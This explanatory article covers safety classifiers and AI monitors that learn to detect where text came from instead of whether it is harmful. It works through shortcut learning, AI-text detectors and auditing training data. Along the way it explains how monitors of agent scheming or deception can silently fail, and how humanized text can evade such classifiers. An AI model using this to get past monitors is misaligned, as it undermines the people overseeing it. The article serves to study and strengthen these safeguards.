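# Safety classifiers that detect where text came from instead of whether it is harmful

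## What it means to detect provenance instead of harm

A safety classifier is a program meant to detect a *target property*, such as harm, falsehood or deception, in text or in records of what an AI system has done. Developers usually build one by labeling examples as harmful or harmless and fitting a model to the labels. The model learns whatever in the examples predicts the label, which may be something other than harm. If a language model wrote most of the harmful examples and people wrote most of the harmless ones, signs of machine authorship predict the label very well.

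An example's *provenance* is its source. A *shortcut* is a feature other than the target property that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Provenance is an especially hard shortcut to catch because developers usually draw their test examples from the same sources as their training examples. A classifier that has learned to recognise the source will then pass its test, often with a very high score.

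### The classifiers and their scores

Several kinds of system can go wrong in this way. One is the *guard model*, a language model trained to label prompts or replies as harmful or harmless, which typically acts as a filter around a chatbot. For example, *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly small guard model from the chip company NVIDIA. The model takes in a user's prompt, any accompanying image, and the assistant's reply, and returns a verdict of safe or unsafe. On request, it also lists the kinds of harm it found.

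A *monitor* reads an AI's outputs, actions or internal activity and flags misbehaviour. Many monitors are ordinary language models instructed to do this. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tests whether such monitors can tell from an AI's solution or its written reasoning that the AI misbehaved, for instance by slipping in harmful code or manipulating the outcome of a task. When the AI is an agent that uses software tools to work through a task, the monitor reads the *trajectory*, the full record of messages, tool calls and results.

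A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that developers train on a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. A *reward model* learns from pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one, and it scores new responses. Developers use those scores to train other models, so a mistaken preference in the reward model can pass into them.

Studies of these classifiers often report three measures. *Recall* is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of other cases that it flags. Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the classifier flags a text. *AUROC*, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the chance that a random true case scores higher than a random other case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC depends only on ranking, a classifier with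 a fairly high AUROC can still flag every text at the threshold its operators chose.

### Why harmful and harmless examples come from different places

The problem arises because real examples of harmful text are rare. When Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built the OpenAI moderation system described in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, they found self-harm in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled, and hateful content involving threats in 0.017%. At that rate, 10,000 random prompts would contain about four examples of self-harm. The team therefore had the language model GPT-3 write more examples. Their template for self-harm texts had slots for the narrator, the time of the event, the type of text (such as an online forum post), the writing level and a required word. They filled these slots with random values to encourage variety.

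Real examples of misbehaviour by AI agents are even scarcer. IT Brief Australia reported that OpenAI ran a monitor over tens of millions of its internal coding trajectories in five months, and that no real conversation reached the highest severity level, which is meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 reached a moderate level, many of them because staff were deliberately trying to provoke the system. This is good news about the agents, but it leaves developers with almost no naturally occurring examples to train on.

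Legal and ethical constraints also encourage developers to use synthetic text for harmful examples and existing text for harmless ones. Singh and colleagues generate synthetic data for harms that are scarce, legally restricted or unsafe for annotators to produce. Their safe examples include an existing collection of harmless documents, charts and diagrams, added to stop the guard from flagging ordinary professional material. Harmless text is plentiful, so developers seldom need to generate it.

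The same asymmetry appears in test sets whose builders were watching for it. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark for systems that supervise language models, has an input set of 1,100 harmful and 300 benign texts. The builders used a mix of hand-written, borrowed and synthetic examples for the harmful categories so that no single author or source would dominate. A language model wrote 380 of the harmful texts and none of the benign ones, so every text from the generator in that set is harmful. The builders paraphrased all 380 to suppress the generator's fingerprints, which is sensible, but how well it works depends on how much of those fingerprints paraphrasing removes.

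Synthetic training data has this flaw only when being synthetic goes along with being harmful. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, a 2026 paper on catching agents that covertly pursue their own goals, also starts from the observation that hand-made examples are costly. It uses two automated pipelines to generate 2,000 trajectories, balanced between scheming and benign. Generated prompts still tend to be cleaner and more uniform than what real users type, and the technical report *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), on a guard model trained on synthetic data, warns that this inflates apparent accuracy.

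### Three kinds of provenance

The clearest case is a classifier that detects whether a human or a machine wrote the text. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, found that detectors tended to label machine-written news as fake even when it was true.

The problem remains even when every text is machine-written, because language models differ from one another. Developers of guard models need harmful replies as well as harmful prompts, but safety-trained models usually refuse to write such replies. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that developers therefore often take the harmless replies from safety-trained models and the harmful ones from models without that training. A classifier can then predict the label by identifying which model wrote the text. In *When Lie Detectors Learn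 Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues report a lie detector whose recall fell from 89% to 2% when the honest and deceptive texts came from the same model.

Provenance also includes how someone got the model to behave as it did, which is the easiest kind to overlook because a single model may have written all the text. For example, chatbots have historically been reluctant to deceive, so researchers who want examples of deception commonly place the model in a fictional scenario that encourages it. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss a scenario in which the instructions cast the model as a secret service agent guarding a classified facility. They doubt that a model playing such a part is a good example of *strategic* deception, by which they mean a systematic attempt to create a false belief in order to achieve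 some outcome. In addition, if only the deceptive examples follow an instruction to play a part, a classifier can do well just by recognising the instruction or the theatrical style it produces.

Researchers describe part of this difference with the terms *on-policy*, for text the model under study produced on its own, and *off-policy*, for text someone else wrote or forced on the model. Researchers at Anthropic tested the hypothesis that lie detectors fail because they learn the wrong features from off-policy lies. To do so, they elicited on-policy lies from openly available models in 12 settings.

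These kinds of provenance can overlap in one dataset. Harmful and harmless examples may differ in author, model and prompt at the same time, and removing one of these differences leaves the others.

### A worked example

A source cue can badly mislead a classifier even when the classifier has also learned something true about harm. In an invented example, a language model wrote 475 of 500 harmful texts and 25 of 500 harmless texts, and people wrote the rest. A rule that calls every machine-written text harmful and every human-written text harmless gets 950 of the 1,000 right, which is 95% accuracy, without considering what any text is about.

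Suppose there is also a real but noisy sign of harm that appears in 85% of the harmful texts and 15% of the harmless ones. A classifier using only this sign would be 85% accurate. We call texts with the sign "harmful-looking" and texts without it "harmless-looking."

Bayes' rule gives the best way to combine the two cues. It is easiest to apply in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that a text is harmful divided by the probability that it is harmless. Zero means an even chance, and positive values favour harm. The log-odds are the sum of the two cues' contributions if harmful and harmless texts are equally common, as they are in this collection, and the cues are independent given the label. Independence here means that machine-written and human texts with the same label are equally likely to show the sign.

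Machine authorship contributes ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94. Human authorship contributes the same amount with a minus sign. The sign of harm contributes ln(0.85 / 0.15) = 1.73 if present and −1.73 if absent. For a machine-written text that looks harmless the total is

2.94 − 1.73 = 1.21,

which corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1.21), or 77%, that the text is harmful. A human text that looks harmful gets −1.21, or 23%.

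| Text | Among 500 harmful | Among 500 harmless | Log-odds of harm | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written, looks harmful | 404 | 4 | 4.68 | 99% |
| Machine-written, looks harmless | 71 | 21 | 1.21 | 77% |
| Human-written, looks harmful | 21 | 71 | −1.21 | 23% |
| Human-written, looks harmless | 4 | 404 | −4.68 | 1% |

The 77% is accurate within this collection, where 71 of the about 92 machine-written texts that look harmless are harmful. But with the threshold at 50%, the verdict depends only on the source in all four rows, and the sign of harm affects only how confident the classifier is. On a test set drawn from the same collection, the combined classifier has a recall of 95%, a false positive rate of 5% and an AUROC of about 0.98, which would please most developers.

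Then someone uses the classifier to monitor an AI system. Everything the system produces is machine-written, so the source cue adds 2.94 to every score. Harmful-looking outputs get 99% and harmless-looking ones get 77%. At a threshold of 50%, the classifier flags them all, so its recall and false positive rate are both 100%.

Adding a constant to every score doesn't change their ranking. If the operators notice the problem and raise the threshold to 90%, they get the same results as they would from the sign of harm alone: 85% recall, a 15% false positive rate and an AUROC of 0.85. At these rates, most alarms will be false when harm is rare. With one harmful text in 2,500, the rate Markov and colleagues found for self-harm, 100,000 outputs would contain 40 harmful ones. The classifier would catch 34 of these and raise about 15,000 false alarms.

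The shift can also be downward. Suppose the source cue separates two language models, with the harmless examples coming from a safety-trained model and the harmful ones from a model without safety training, in the same 95-to-5 proportions. If the operators deploy the classifier on the safety-trained model, the constant is now −2.94. Even harmful-looking outputs reach only 23%, and the classifier flags nothing. This is arguably more dangerous than an upward shift, because operators would notice on the first day if a monitor flagged everything, but a monitor that never flags anything looks much like one watching a well-behaved system.

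The example also assumes, in the classifier's favor, that training has fully extracted the sign of harm. Real training may not do so. If the source already explains most of the labels, the classifier gains little from learning a subtler feature. In the extreme case it learns only the source, so its AUROC on the output of a single AI system is 0.5, and no threshold separates harmful from harmless text better than chance.

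### Earlier cases of the same error

Machine learning researchers had seen this failure many times before anyone worried about guard models. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped many instances under the name "shortcut learning" and illustrated them with a toy experiment. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to use location and ignore shape.

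At least three rules fitted the training pictures: one based on shape, one on location, and one on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The data did not show that shape was the intended rule, and more pictures of the same sort would not have helped. Which rule a network learns depends partly on its design and partly on its training objective. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut, because it processes every part of an image in the same way. The usual training objective for classification encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, which is the reason to doubt that a classifier with a strong source cue will learn much about harm.

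In language data, the way examples are written can reveal their labels. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) studied a task in which a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or leaves it open. To build the datasets, paid workers were given a first sentence and wrote a second one for each of the three labels. The researchers trained a simple word-counting classifier on the second sentences alone. The task should be impossible without the first sentence, but the classifier got 67.0% right on one large dataset, SNLI, and about 53% on another, MultiNLI, where always choosing the most common label gets about 35%.

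The workers' habits explain this. When asked for a contradiction, they often used words like "nobody" and "no". When asked for an implied sentence, they wrote a short, vaguer version of the first one, changing "dog" to "animal", for example. The researchers then tested three of the strongest systems of the time on only the items that the word-counting classifier had got wrong. The best system's accuracy on SNLI dropped from 86.5% to 72.7%. Some of those items may be difficult for other reasons, so the drop doesn't measure reliance on the artifacts alone. But 72.7% is still far above guessing, so the systems had learned part of the task along with the shortcut, like the combined classifier in the worked example.

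The closest precedent comes from medical imaging, where classifiers used an image's source as a shortcut to the diagnosis. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that identified the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was at each hospital. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examines a more extreme version. Several groups had trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one repository and negative X-rays from another, so any systematic difference between the repositories correlated perfectly with the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive images taken from journal figures and websites and more than 112,000 negative images from a single American hospital. Their models scored highly on held-out images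 from the same repositories but lost half of their predictive performance on images from a Spanish region.

To find out what the models were using, the researchers mapped the regions of each image that most affected the prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the image borders and, frequently, the small letters that technicians place on an X-ray to mark left and right. The style of these letters differed between the repositories. The researchers then swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image. This raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image and lowered them for the positive one, by significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size did.

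Models trained on the Spanish data, where the positive and negative images came from the same region, also did badly on outside images, so roughly matching the sources was not enough. Some of the confounds, such as how the patient was positioned, held in both collections. A model could therefore keep part of its score on outside data by relying on those confounds, so even an external test can overstate how well it works.

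Classifiers that screen prompts for attacks on AI systems show the same pattern. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, assembled 18 public datasets of malicious and benign prompts and merged two of them for testing, leaving 17. Six were entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so for those 11, recognising the dataset was enough to know the label. A classifier trained to identify the dataset from a language model's internal features was right 96.6% of the time. A probe for malicious prompts reached an AUROC of 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 on datasets it had never seen. Single-label datasets explain only part of this drop, since accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 percentage points on five datasets that contained both malicious and benign prompts. Unseen datasets may contain unfamiliar attacks as well as an unfamiliar style, and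 we can't tell from the drop alone how much each contributed.

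## How machine-generated text is recognised, and when recognition fails

A harm classifier can use a text's source as a shortcut only if the text contains cues to that source. Machine-written text contains several kinds of cues, which researchers know a good deal about from building *AI-text detectors*, programs that judge whether a person or a machine wrote something. A harm classifier that accidentally learns the same cues will tend to make the same mistakes as these detectors.

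### Cues that give machine text away

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then choosing one that is usually fairly likely. *A Survey of AI-generated Text Forensic Systems* (Kumarage, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) calls this tendency a frequency bias and contrasts it with human writing, which is less predictable.

Crude generators repeat themselves, so counting distinct words can identify their text. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on screening training data for machine text, points out that a competent modern model has a subtler effect on vocabulary. It keeps a broad vocabulary but uses fewer of the rarest words and phrases.

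Layout and sentence rhythm also differ. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, measured dozens of such features in two large benchmark collections, PAN CLEF and COLING. These are some of the averages:

| Feature | PAN CLEF, human | PAN CLEF, machine | COLING, human | COLING, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs per text | 26.4 | 17.9 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
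| Variation in sentence length (words) | 14.7 | 8.6 | 8.9 | 7.9 |
| Grammatical errors per text | 14.1 | 6.4 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| Distinct words as a share of all words | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Discourse markers per text | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.55 |

In both collections, the machine texts have fewer paragraphs, more uniform sentences and fewer errors. The differences in the last two rows reverse between the collections, so a classifier that learned them from PAN CLEF would be wrong on COLING. Some of the differences arise because the machine texts are shorter, and shorter texts repeat fewer words.

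Stock phrases and punctuation can even reveal which company made a model. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave AI models stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 language models and asked which model had written each. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In its explanations, it mentioned, for example, that OpenAI's models omit the comma before "and" in a list, that Google's give invented people the same common names, and that Anthropic's put spaces around dashes.

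### Perplexity

The usual measure of predictable word choice is *perplexity*. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) describes it as a measure of how likely a sequence of words is under a given language model. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i | all earlier tokens) ).

Perplexity is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token, changing the sign and undoing the logarithm. The result is roughly the number of equally likely options the model had at each step, so low perplexity means predictable text.

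In an invented example, a model treats each word of "The weather was very cold" as one token and gives the five words probabilities of 0.10, 0.02, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.25. The logarithms are −2.30, −3.91, −0.92, −2.30 and −1.39, which average −2.16, so the perplexity is e^2.16, or about 8.7. If "very" is replaced with "spitefully", which has a probability of 0.0001, and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity roughly quadruples to about 35.

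The simplest detectors label a text as machine-written if its perplexity is below some threshold. They can fail because people also write predictable sentences, especially about predictable subjects, so a person's weather report may well have lower perplexity than a machine's short story.

### The DetectGPT test

DetectGPT partly avoids this problem by comparing each text with slightly altered versions of itself. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, start from the hypothesis that small rewrites of a model's own text usually make it less probable under that model, while small rewrites of human text may make it more or less probable. The test has four steps:

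1. Hide random two-word stretches of the text until about 15% of the words are hidden, and have a second model fill the gaps. Repeat this to get many slightly rewritten versions. The researchers used 100.
2. Use the suspected source model to compute the log-probability of the original and of every rewrite.
3. Subtract the average log-probability of the rewrites from that of the original.
4. Divide the difference by the standard deviation of the rewrites' log-probabilities. If the result exceeds a threshold, label the text as machine-written.

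The quantity in step 3 is

d(x) = log p(x) − (1/k) × Σ log p(x̃ᵢ),

where x is the original and x̃₁ to x̃ₖ are the rewrites. For example, suppose a text has a log-probability of −210 and four rewrites have −222, −218, −226 and −214. The rewrites average −220, so d is 10. Their standard deviation is about 5.2, which gives a score of 1.9. If another text has −260 and its rewrites have −254, −266, −263 and −257, d is 0. The first text looks machine-written and the second doesn't.

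This quantity is called "curvature" because log-probability can be pictured as a landscape in which similar texts lie close together. Machine text tends to lie near a peak, where any small change to the text lowers its log-probability. Human text tends to lie on a slope, where some changes raise the log-probability and others lower it, so they cancel in the average. Mitchell and colleagues show that d approximates minus half the sum of the landscape's second derivatives, which is large and positive at a peak.

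On news articles, DetectGPT reached an average AUROC of 0.97 across five source models, against 0.83 for average log-probability, which ranks texts exactly as perplexity does. DetectGPT performed worse when it scored texts with a model other than the one that wrote them. This is a serious limitation because the source is often unknown and companies don't always let outsiders see their models' probabilities. A successor, *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023), replaces the slow rewriting step with a calculation on the probabilities of individual tokens.

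### What the best detectors can do now

The best detectors of late 2026 make very few mistakes on complete, unedited machine text in English. Desai and colleagues compared trained detectors with AI models given a simple prompt, using 36,427 documents from 24 benchmarks. Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a smaller test in which Pangram and its competitor GPTZero made no errors on 200 human texts and 200 texts from recent models.

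So a strong enough classifier can still find the cues. But a harm classifier learns its source cue as a by-product of training on whatever data its developers collected. Nobody tunes that cue to avoid false positives, so it probably works more like the cruder detectors than like Pangram. Those detectors' failures are therefore still relevant, even where the best products have overcome them.

### Non-native writers

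The best-known failure is mistaking second-language writing for machine-generated text. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul et al., 2023) tested seven widely used detectors on 91 essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average the detectors labelled 61.22% of the TOEFL essays as machine-written, compared with 5.19% of the American ones. All seven wrongly flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

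The two groups differed in more than their first language, but a second experiment suggests that word choice caused the difference in false positive rates. When the researchers had ChatGPT make the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays more like a native speaker's, the average false positive rate fell to 11.77%, so the detectors were more likely to classify the essays as human-written after a machine had edited them. When ChatGPT simplified the wording of the American essays, the rate rose to 56.65%.

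These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the samples were small and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested openly available detectors on a much larger sample of non-native speakers' writing. It used 135,389 manuscripts from an editing company, along with the versions the company's human editors had corrected. About 105,000 of the pairs date from 2018 to 2022, when few authors could have used a chatbot.

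The false positive rates of 13 detectors on these older manuscripts ranged from 0.0% to 100%, but much of that spread may come from the researchers' deliberate use of a single fixed threshold for all of them. The effect of editing is more informative. The same edits raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered that of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 16.7% to 7.6%. The edits changed neither the author nor the content, so the detectors were responding to style. The study included no native writers and no commercial detectors, so it doesn't show whether the gap that Liang and colleagues found persists in today's best products.

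### Edited and paraphrased text

When a machine has lightly edited a person's text, it is unclear whether a detector should flag it. For *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite 642 published abstracts. Neither Pangram (an earlier version, 3.2) nor GPTZero flagged any of the originals from 2013 to 2015. After Gemini had polished the prose of those abstracts, Pangram flagged 64.4% of them and GPTZero 37.6%. These flags are not clearly errors, because Gemini chose some of the words, but the research and the claims were still the authors' own.

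The researchers then put the machine-written versions through Undetectable AI, a commercial "humanizer" that rewrites text to evade detection. Each detector flagged 4% or fewer of the rewritten texts. A single extra instruction to the generator used to be enough to evade most detection. In 2023, Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rewrite its own college application essays in literary language, and detection fell from 100% to 13%.

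A detector's error rate depends on how its user treats partial cases, such as a verdict of "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero had very low false positive rates on essays from before ChatGPT, but Pangram's rate was much higher if "mixed" counted as AI use. The error rate also depends on the kind of human text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that detector thresholds set to give 1% false positives on benchmark texts gave higher rates on real web pages from before GPT-3.5.

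### Newer generators

A detector can also fail on text from models that were not covered in its training. Hanley and Durumeric (2023), in *Machine-Made Media*, tested a detector that OpenAI had trained on the output of GPT-2. The detector identified 56% of the machine-written news articles in a benchmark of older generators but only 4.9% of articles by GPT-3.5.

The evidence is mixed on whether newer models write more like people and so are harder to detect. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) found the newest of three generations of models somewhat harder to detect, although newer detectors performed better on all three. *LLMTrace* (2025) did not find newer models harder to detect, and suggests that detection depends on how well the detector's training data covered each generator. The results of Pudasaini and colleagues fit that explanation better, because neither of the two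 generators below was consistently harder to detect. Their best detector trained on PAN CLEF missed 23% of texts by GPT-5.2 and 0.4% of those by Gemini 3 Pro, while their best detector trained on COLING missed 3% and 18%, respectively.

The same study also found a detector relying on a shortcut. On 10,000 test texts from COLING, the COLING-trained detector missed only 139 of 6,280 machine-written texts, but it flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human ones, or 74%. Its most influential feature was the number of paragraphs. The human texts it passed had a median of 17 paragraphs, while those it flagged had a median of one, as did the machine texts it caught. The detector appears to have learned that a single block of text is machine-written, a pattern that reflects how the collection was assembled more than how machines write. Hanley and Durumeric had guarded against one such artefact by training on human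 and machine articles of similar length, with medians of 224 and 210 words.

### What a harm classifier inherits

The worked example in the previous section assumed that the classifier always recognised the source correctly. Because the verdict in that example depended only on the source, a mistake about the source also produces a wrong estimate of harm. A harmless text written by a person should get a 1% probability of harm, but if the classifier mistakes it for machine-generated text, it assigns a probability of 77% and flags the text.

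The false positive rate on harmless human text therefore equals the rate at which the classifier mistakes that text for machine-written text. With the average error rates of the 2023 detectors, it would flag about 61% of harmless texts by writers like the TOEFL candidates and about 5% of those by writers like the American pupils. The classifier also misses harmful machine-written text that passes for human, which scores 23% and goes through. Someone could therefore defeat it by running harmful text through a humanizer, without changing what the text says. Harmful text written by a person also gets through.

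These rates only illustrate the mechanism, since every classifier learns its own mixture of cues. One that has learned more about harm would be less prone to these errors. The direction of the errors depends on the training data. If machines wrote the harmless examples, the classifier will miss too much harmful text that reads as machine-written and flag too much harmless text that doesn't.

Other people besides second-language writers are at risk of being wrongly flagged. Karr and colleagues found that abstracts with more long words and academic vocabulary got higher detector scores. Myakala and colleagues tested their screening method on legal documents, clinical notes and computer code because these are naturally repetitive. Their first way of setting thresholds produced about four times the intended rate of false positives, but recalibrating brought the rate close to the target.

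### Using a detector to check a safety classifier

An AI-text detector can help to show whether a safety classifier has learned to detect the source of a text. The basic check is to run both on the same labelled texts and see whether their scores correlate. It must be run separately for harmful and harmless texts. In the collection from the worked example, 95% of the harmful texts and 5% of the harmless ones are machine-written, so even a flawless harm classifier would have a correlation of 0.9 with a flawless detector. Among the harmless texts alone, that correlation disappears, because the flawless classifier gives every text the same low score, whoever wrote it. If a real classifier gives higher harm scores to the harmless texts that the detector rates as more machine-like, that is a reason to suspect that it has learned the source.

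Spearman's rank correlation suits this check because it compares only the order of the scores, and the two systems may use very different scales. Length and topic can create a correlation by themselves, so the analysis should adjust for both. Karr and colleagues did this when they related detector scores to features of the abstracts. They removed the part of each variable that word count predicted, and in a separate analysis they compared each abstract with the average for its field. Adjusting for length changed the correlation between Pangram's score and academic vocabulary only slightly, from 0.336 to 0.337.

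A low correlation between safety scores and detector scores doesn't rule out that the classifier is responding to machine authorship, because detector errors weaken any real association. On abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and their rewrites, the rank correlation between Pangram and GPTZero was 0.74, and it fell to 0.19 after humanizing. If the two detectors measure machine authorship equally well and make independent errors, each has a correlation with it of about √0.74 = 0.86 on ordinary text. A true correlation of 0.50 between safety score and machine authorship would then appear as roughly 0.43 on ordinary text and 0.22 on humanized text. If the detectors share some errors, as seems likely, the observed correlation would be even lower.

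A high correlation is also ambiguous. The detector and the safety classifier may both be responding to formal vocabulary, which people and machines share. That is still a fault in the classifier, and it harms the same writers, but removing machine text from the training data might not fix it. Alternatively, the machine-written harmful texts may be worse than the human ones, perhaps because the prompt asked for explicit detail, and a good classifier should then score them higher. The quickest way to tell some of these cases apart is to read the harmless texts that score high on both. Testing the detector first on human text of the same kind from before ChatGPT also helps, because it shows how often the detector mistakes such writing for machine text.

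The check needs variation in source within each label. If people wrote all the harmless texts, the detector's scores for them differ only because of its errors and the texts' style, so correlating anything with those scores reveals little about source. An ordinary detector also won't help when every text is machine-written and the shortcut is which model wrote it. An AI model could be used to name the source instead, but Desai and colleagues found that even the best, Claude Fable 5.2, identified the company for only 35% of texts from outside the three largest American developers. It attributed nearly all texts by the Chinese model Kimi K3 to Anthropic's Claude. A developer who has records of where each text came from should use them instead of the detector's score.

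## Auditing how the training data were made

Developers can often find a source shortcut in the training data before they train the classifier. The audit has four steps:

1. Record who or what wrote each example, and how.
2. Count the harmful and harmless examples from each source.
3. Train a classifier to predict the source from the text.
4. Train another to predict the label from features that can't express harm, such as length and punctuation.

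### Keeping records

The record for each example should name the author, or the model and its version, and include the full prompt and every filter and formatting step. Filters are easy to leave out of the record, but they can create cues. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built more than 500,000 pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, and had Anthropic's model Claude write both. To keep the harmful requests from being too obvious, their software rejected any pair whose harmful request contained a word such as "hack", "scam" or "steal". It also rejected pairs whose harmless request contained a phrase such as "undetected" or "without getting caught".

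Both rules are sensible, but among the pairs that passed, "hack" can occur only in harmless requests and "undetected" only in harmful ones. A classifier could learn these associations, and the one for "hack" is roughly the opposite of what it needs.

Keeping these records from the start is much easier than reconstructing them later. Wu and Wei document their data in unusual detail, but they could not trace the original request behind about 13,400 of their pairs and no longer have the scripts that collected 17 of their 31 source datasets.

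### Counting sources and labels

The next step is to count the texts in a table with a row for each source and a column for each label. One way to summarise the table is to calculate how often guessing the more common label for each source would be right. In the worked example, where machines wrote 95% of the harmful texts and 5% of the harmless ones, the guess would be right 95% of the time.

This summary can miss a source that appears in only one class. In the input set of the BELLS-O benchmark, a language model wrote 380 of the 1,100 harmful texts and none of the 300 benign ones. Calling every text harmful is right 79% of the time, and knowing the source doesn't improve on that, because most of the texts not written by a model are harmful too. But scoring machine-written texts 1 and all others 0 gives an AUROC of 0.67, where chance is 0.5. The share of harmful examples in each row is therefore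 worth checking as well as the overall accuracy.

A single model needs more than one row if it wrote the harmful and harmless examples from different prompts.

### Predicting the source from the text

The auditor can test whether the texts contain cues to their source by training a classifier to predict it. This classifier should preferably start from the same base model as the planned safety classifier, since a weaker model might miss cues that the safety classifier would find. Texts that share a template or conversation should be kept together in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise the classifier can memorise the template. Wu and Wei group their data this way.

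Source classifiers often do very well. Fomin's dataset classifier, for example, was right 89.1% of the time even when it worked from raw activations. High accuracy isn't a problem by itself, because recognising the source helps a safety classifier only if the source predicts the label. In log-odds, a text that looks machine-written gets a contribution of

ln(share of harmful texts that look machine-written / share of harmless texts that do).

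If machines wrote half of the harmful texts and half of the harmless ones, the two shares are equal and the contribution is ln 1 = 0, however easy the source is to recognise.

When source and label are correlated, the source's contribution to the verdict depends on how well the classifier can recognise it. If the classifier in the worked example could identify the source only 80% of the time, it would classify 77% of harmful texts and 23% of harmless ones as machine-written, and the source's contribution would fall from 2.94 to 1.21. The real sign of harm contributes 1.73, so it would determine the verdict instead. The source would determine it again if the classifier could recognise the source more than about 89% of the time.

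Fomin's prompt classifier shows some of this dependence. Of its 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 lost at least half their weight, or changed sign, when Fomin removed one of the training datasets. Most of these features depended on datasets with only one label. However, deleting all 14 lowered the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features compensated. Fomin also doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the classifier's worse performance on new datasets. Balancing the sources before training is probably easier than searching for individual features afterwards.

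### Predicting the label from form alone

In the last step, the auditor looks for differences between harmful and harmless examples that may be missing from the records. The auditor trains a simple classifier to predict the label from features such as the number of words, paragraphs, capital letters and punctuation marks. The features can include stock opening phrases such as "Sure, here is", but not openings that reveal the subject, such as "How to poison". Gururangan and colleagues used the same logic when they predicted labels from the second sentence alone. If the features don't differ between the labels, the AUROC will usually be within 0.04 of 0.5 with 500 texts per label.

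Even a table of averages can reveal superficial differences between the two sides of a training set. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a paper on reward models, reports the average length and number of hedging words for the preferred and rejected responses in its training pairs. One set of medical pairs was well balanced, with average lengths of 221 and 235 tokens. In a control set, where the preferred response was the politer one, the polite responses were 29% longer, and 41% of them contained an exclamation mark, while none of the other responses did. A rule that picked the response with an exclamation mark, and guessed when there was none, would be right 70.5% of the time.

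A broader test uses all the words in a text but ignores their order. Wu and Wei ran one on public safety datasets and got usable results for 14 of them, with AUROCs from 0.70 to 1.00. A classifier can therefore score high on such a dataset using little more than vocabulary. This doesn't show that the datasets contain source shortcuts, because words can be good evidence of harm. On seven of the 14, a probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 after training on 32 examples.

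The results of the last three steps can be read together:

| Do source and label go together? | Is the source predictable from the text? | Is the label predictable from form alone? | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A shortcut is available and easy to learn. A high score on test data from the same sources is weak evidence of harm detection. |
| Yes | Yes | No | A shortcut is still available, through vocabulary or style that the simple features miss. |
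| Yes | No | No | The risk is low if the auditing classifier was as capable as the safety classifier will be. |
| No | Yes | No | Recognising the source doesn't help to predict the label. |
| No | Yes or no | Yes | The labels differ in form for some other reason, such as an unrecorded prompt or filter. |

Harmful and harmless examples can differ in form without any mistake in the data. For example, harmful instructions may be longer than harmless replies because they are more detailed. But a classifier that relies on length will miss short harmful replies. If the audit finds a problem, the best remedy is usually to collect the missing kind of example, though reweighting the existing ones may help.

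### What synthetic harmful text looks like

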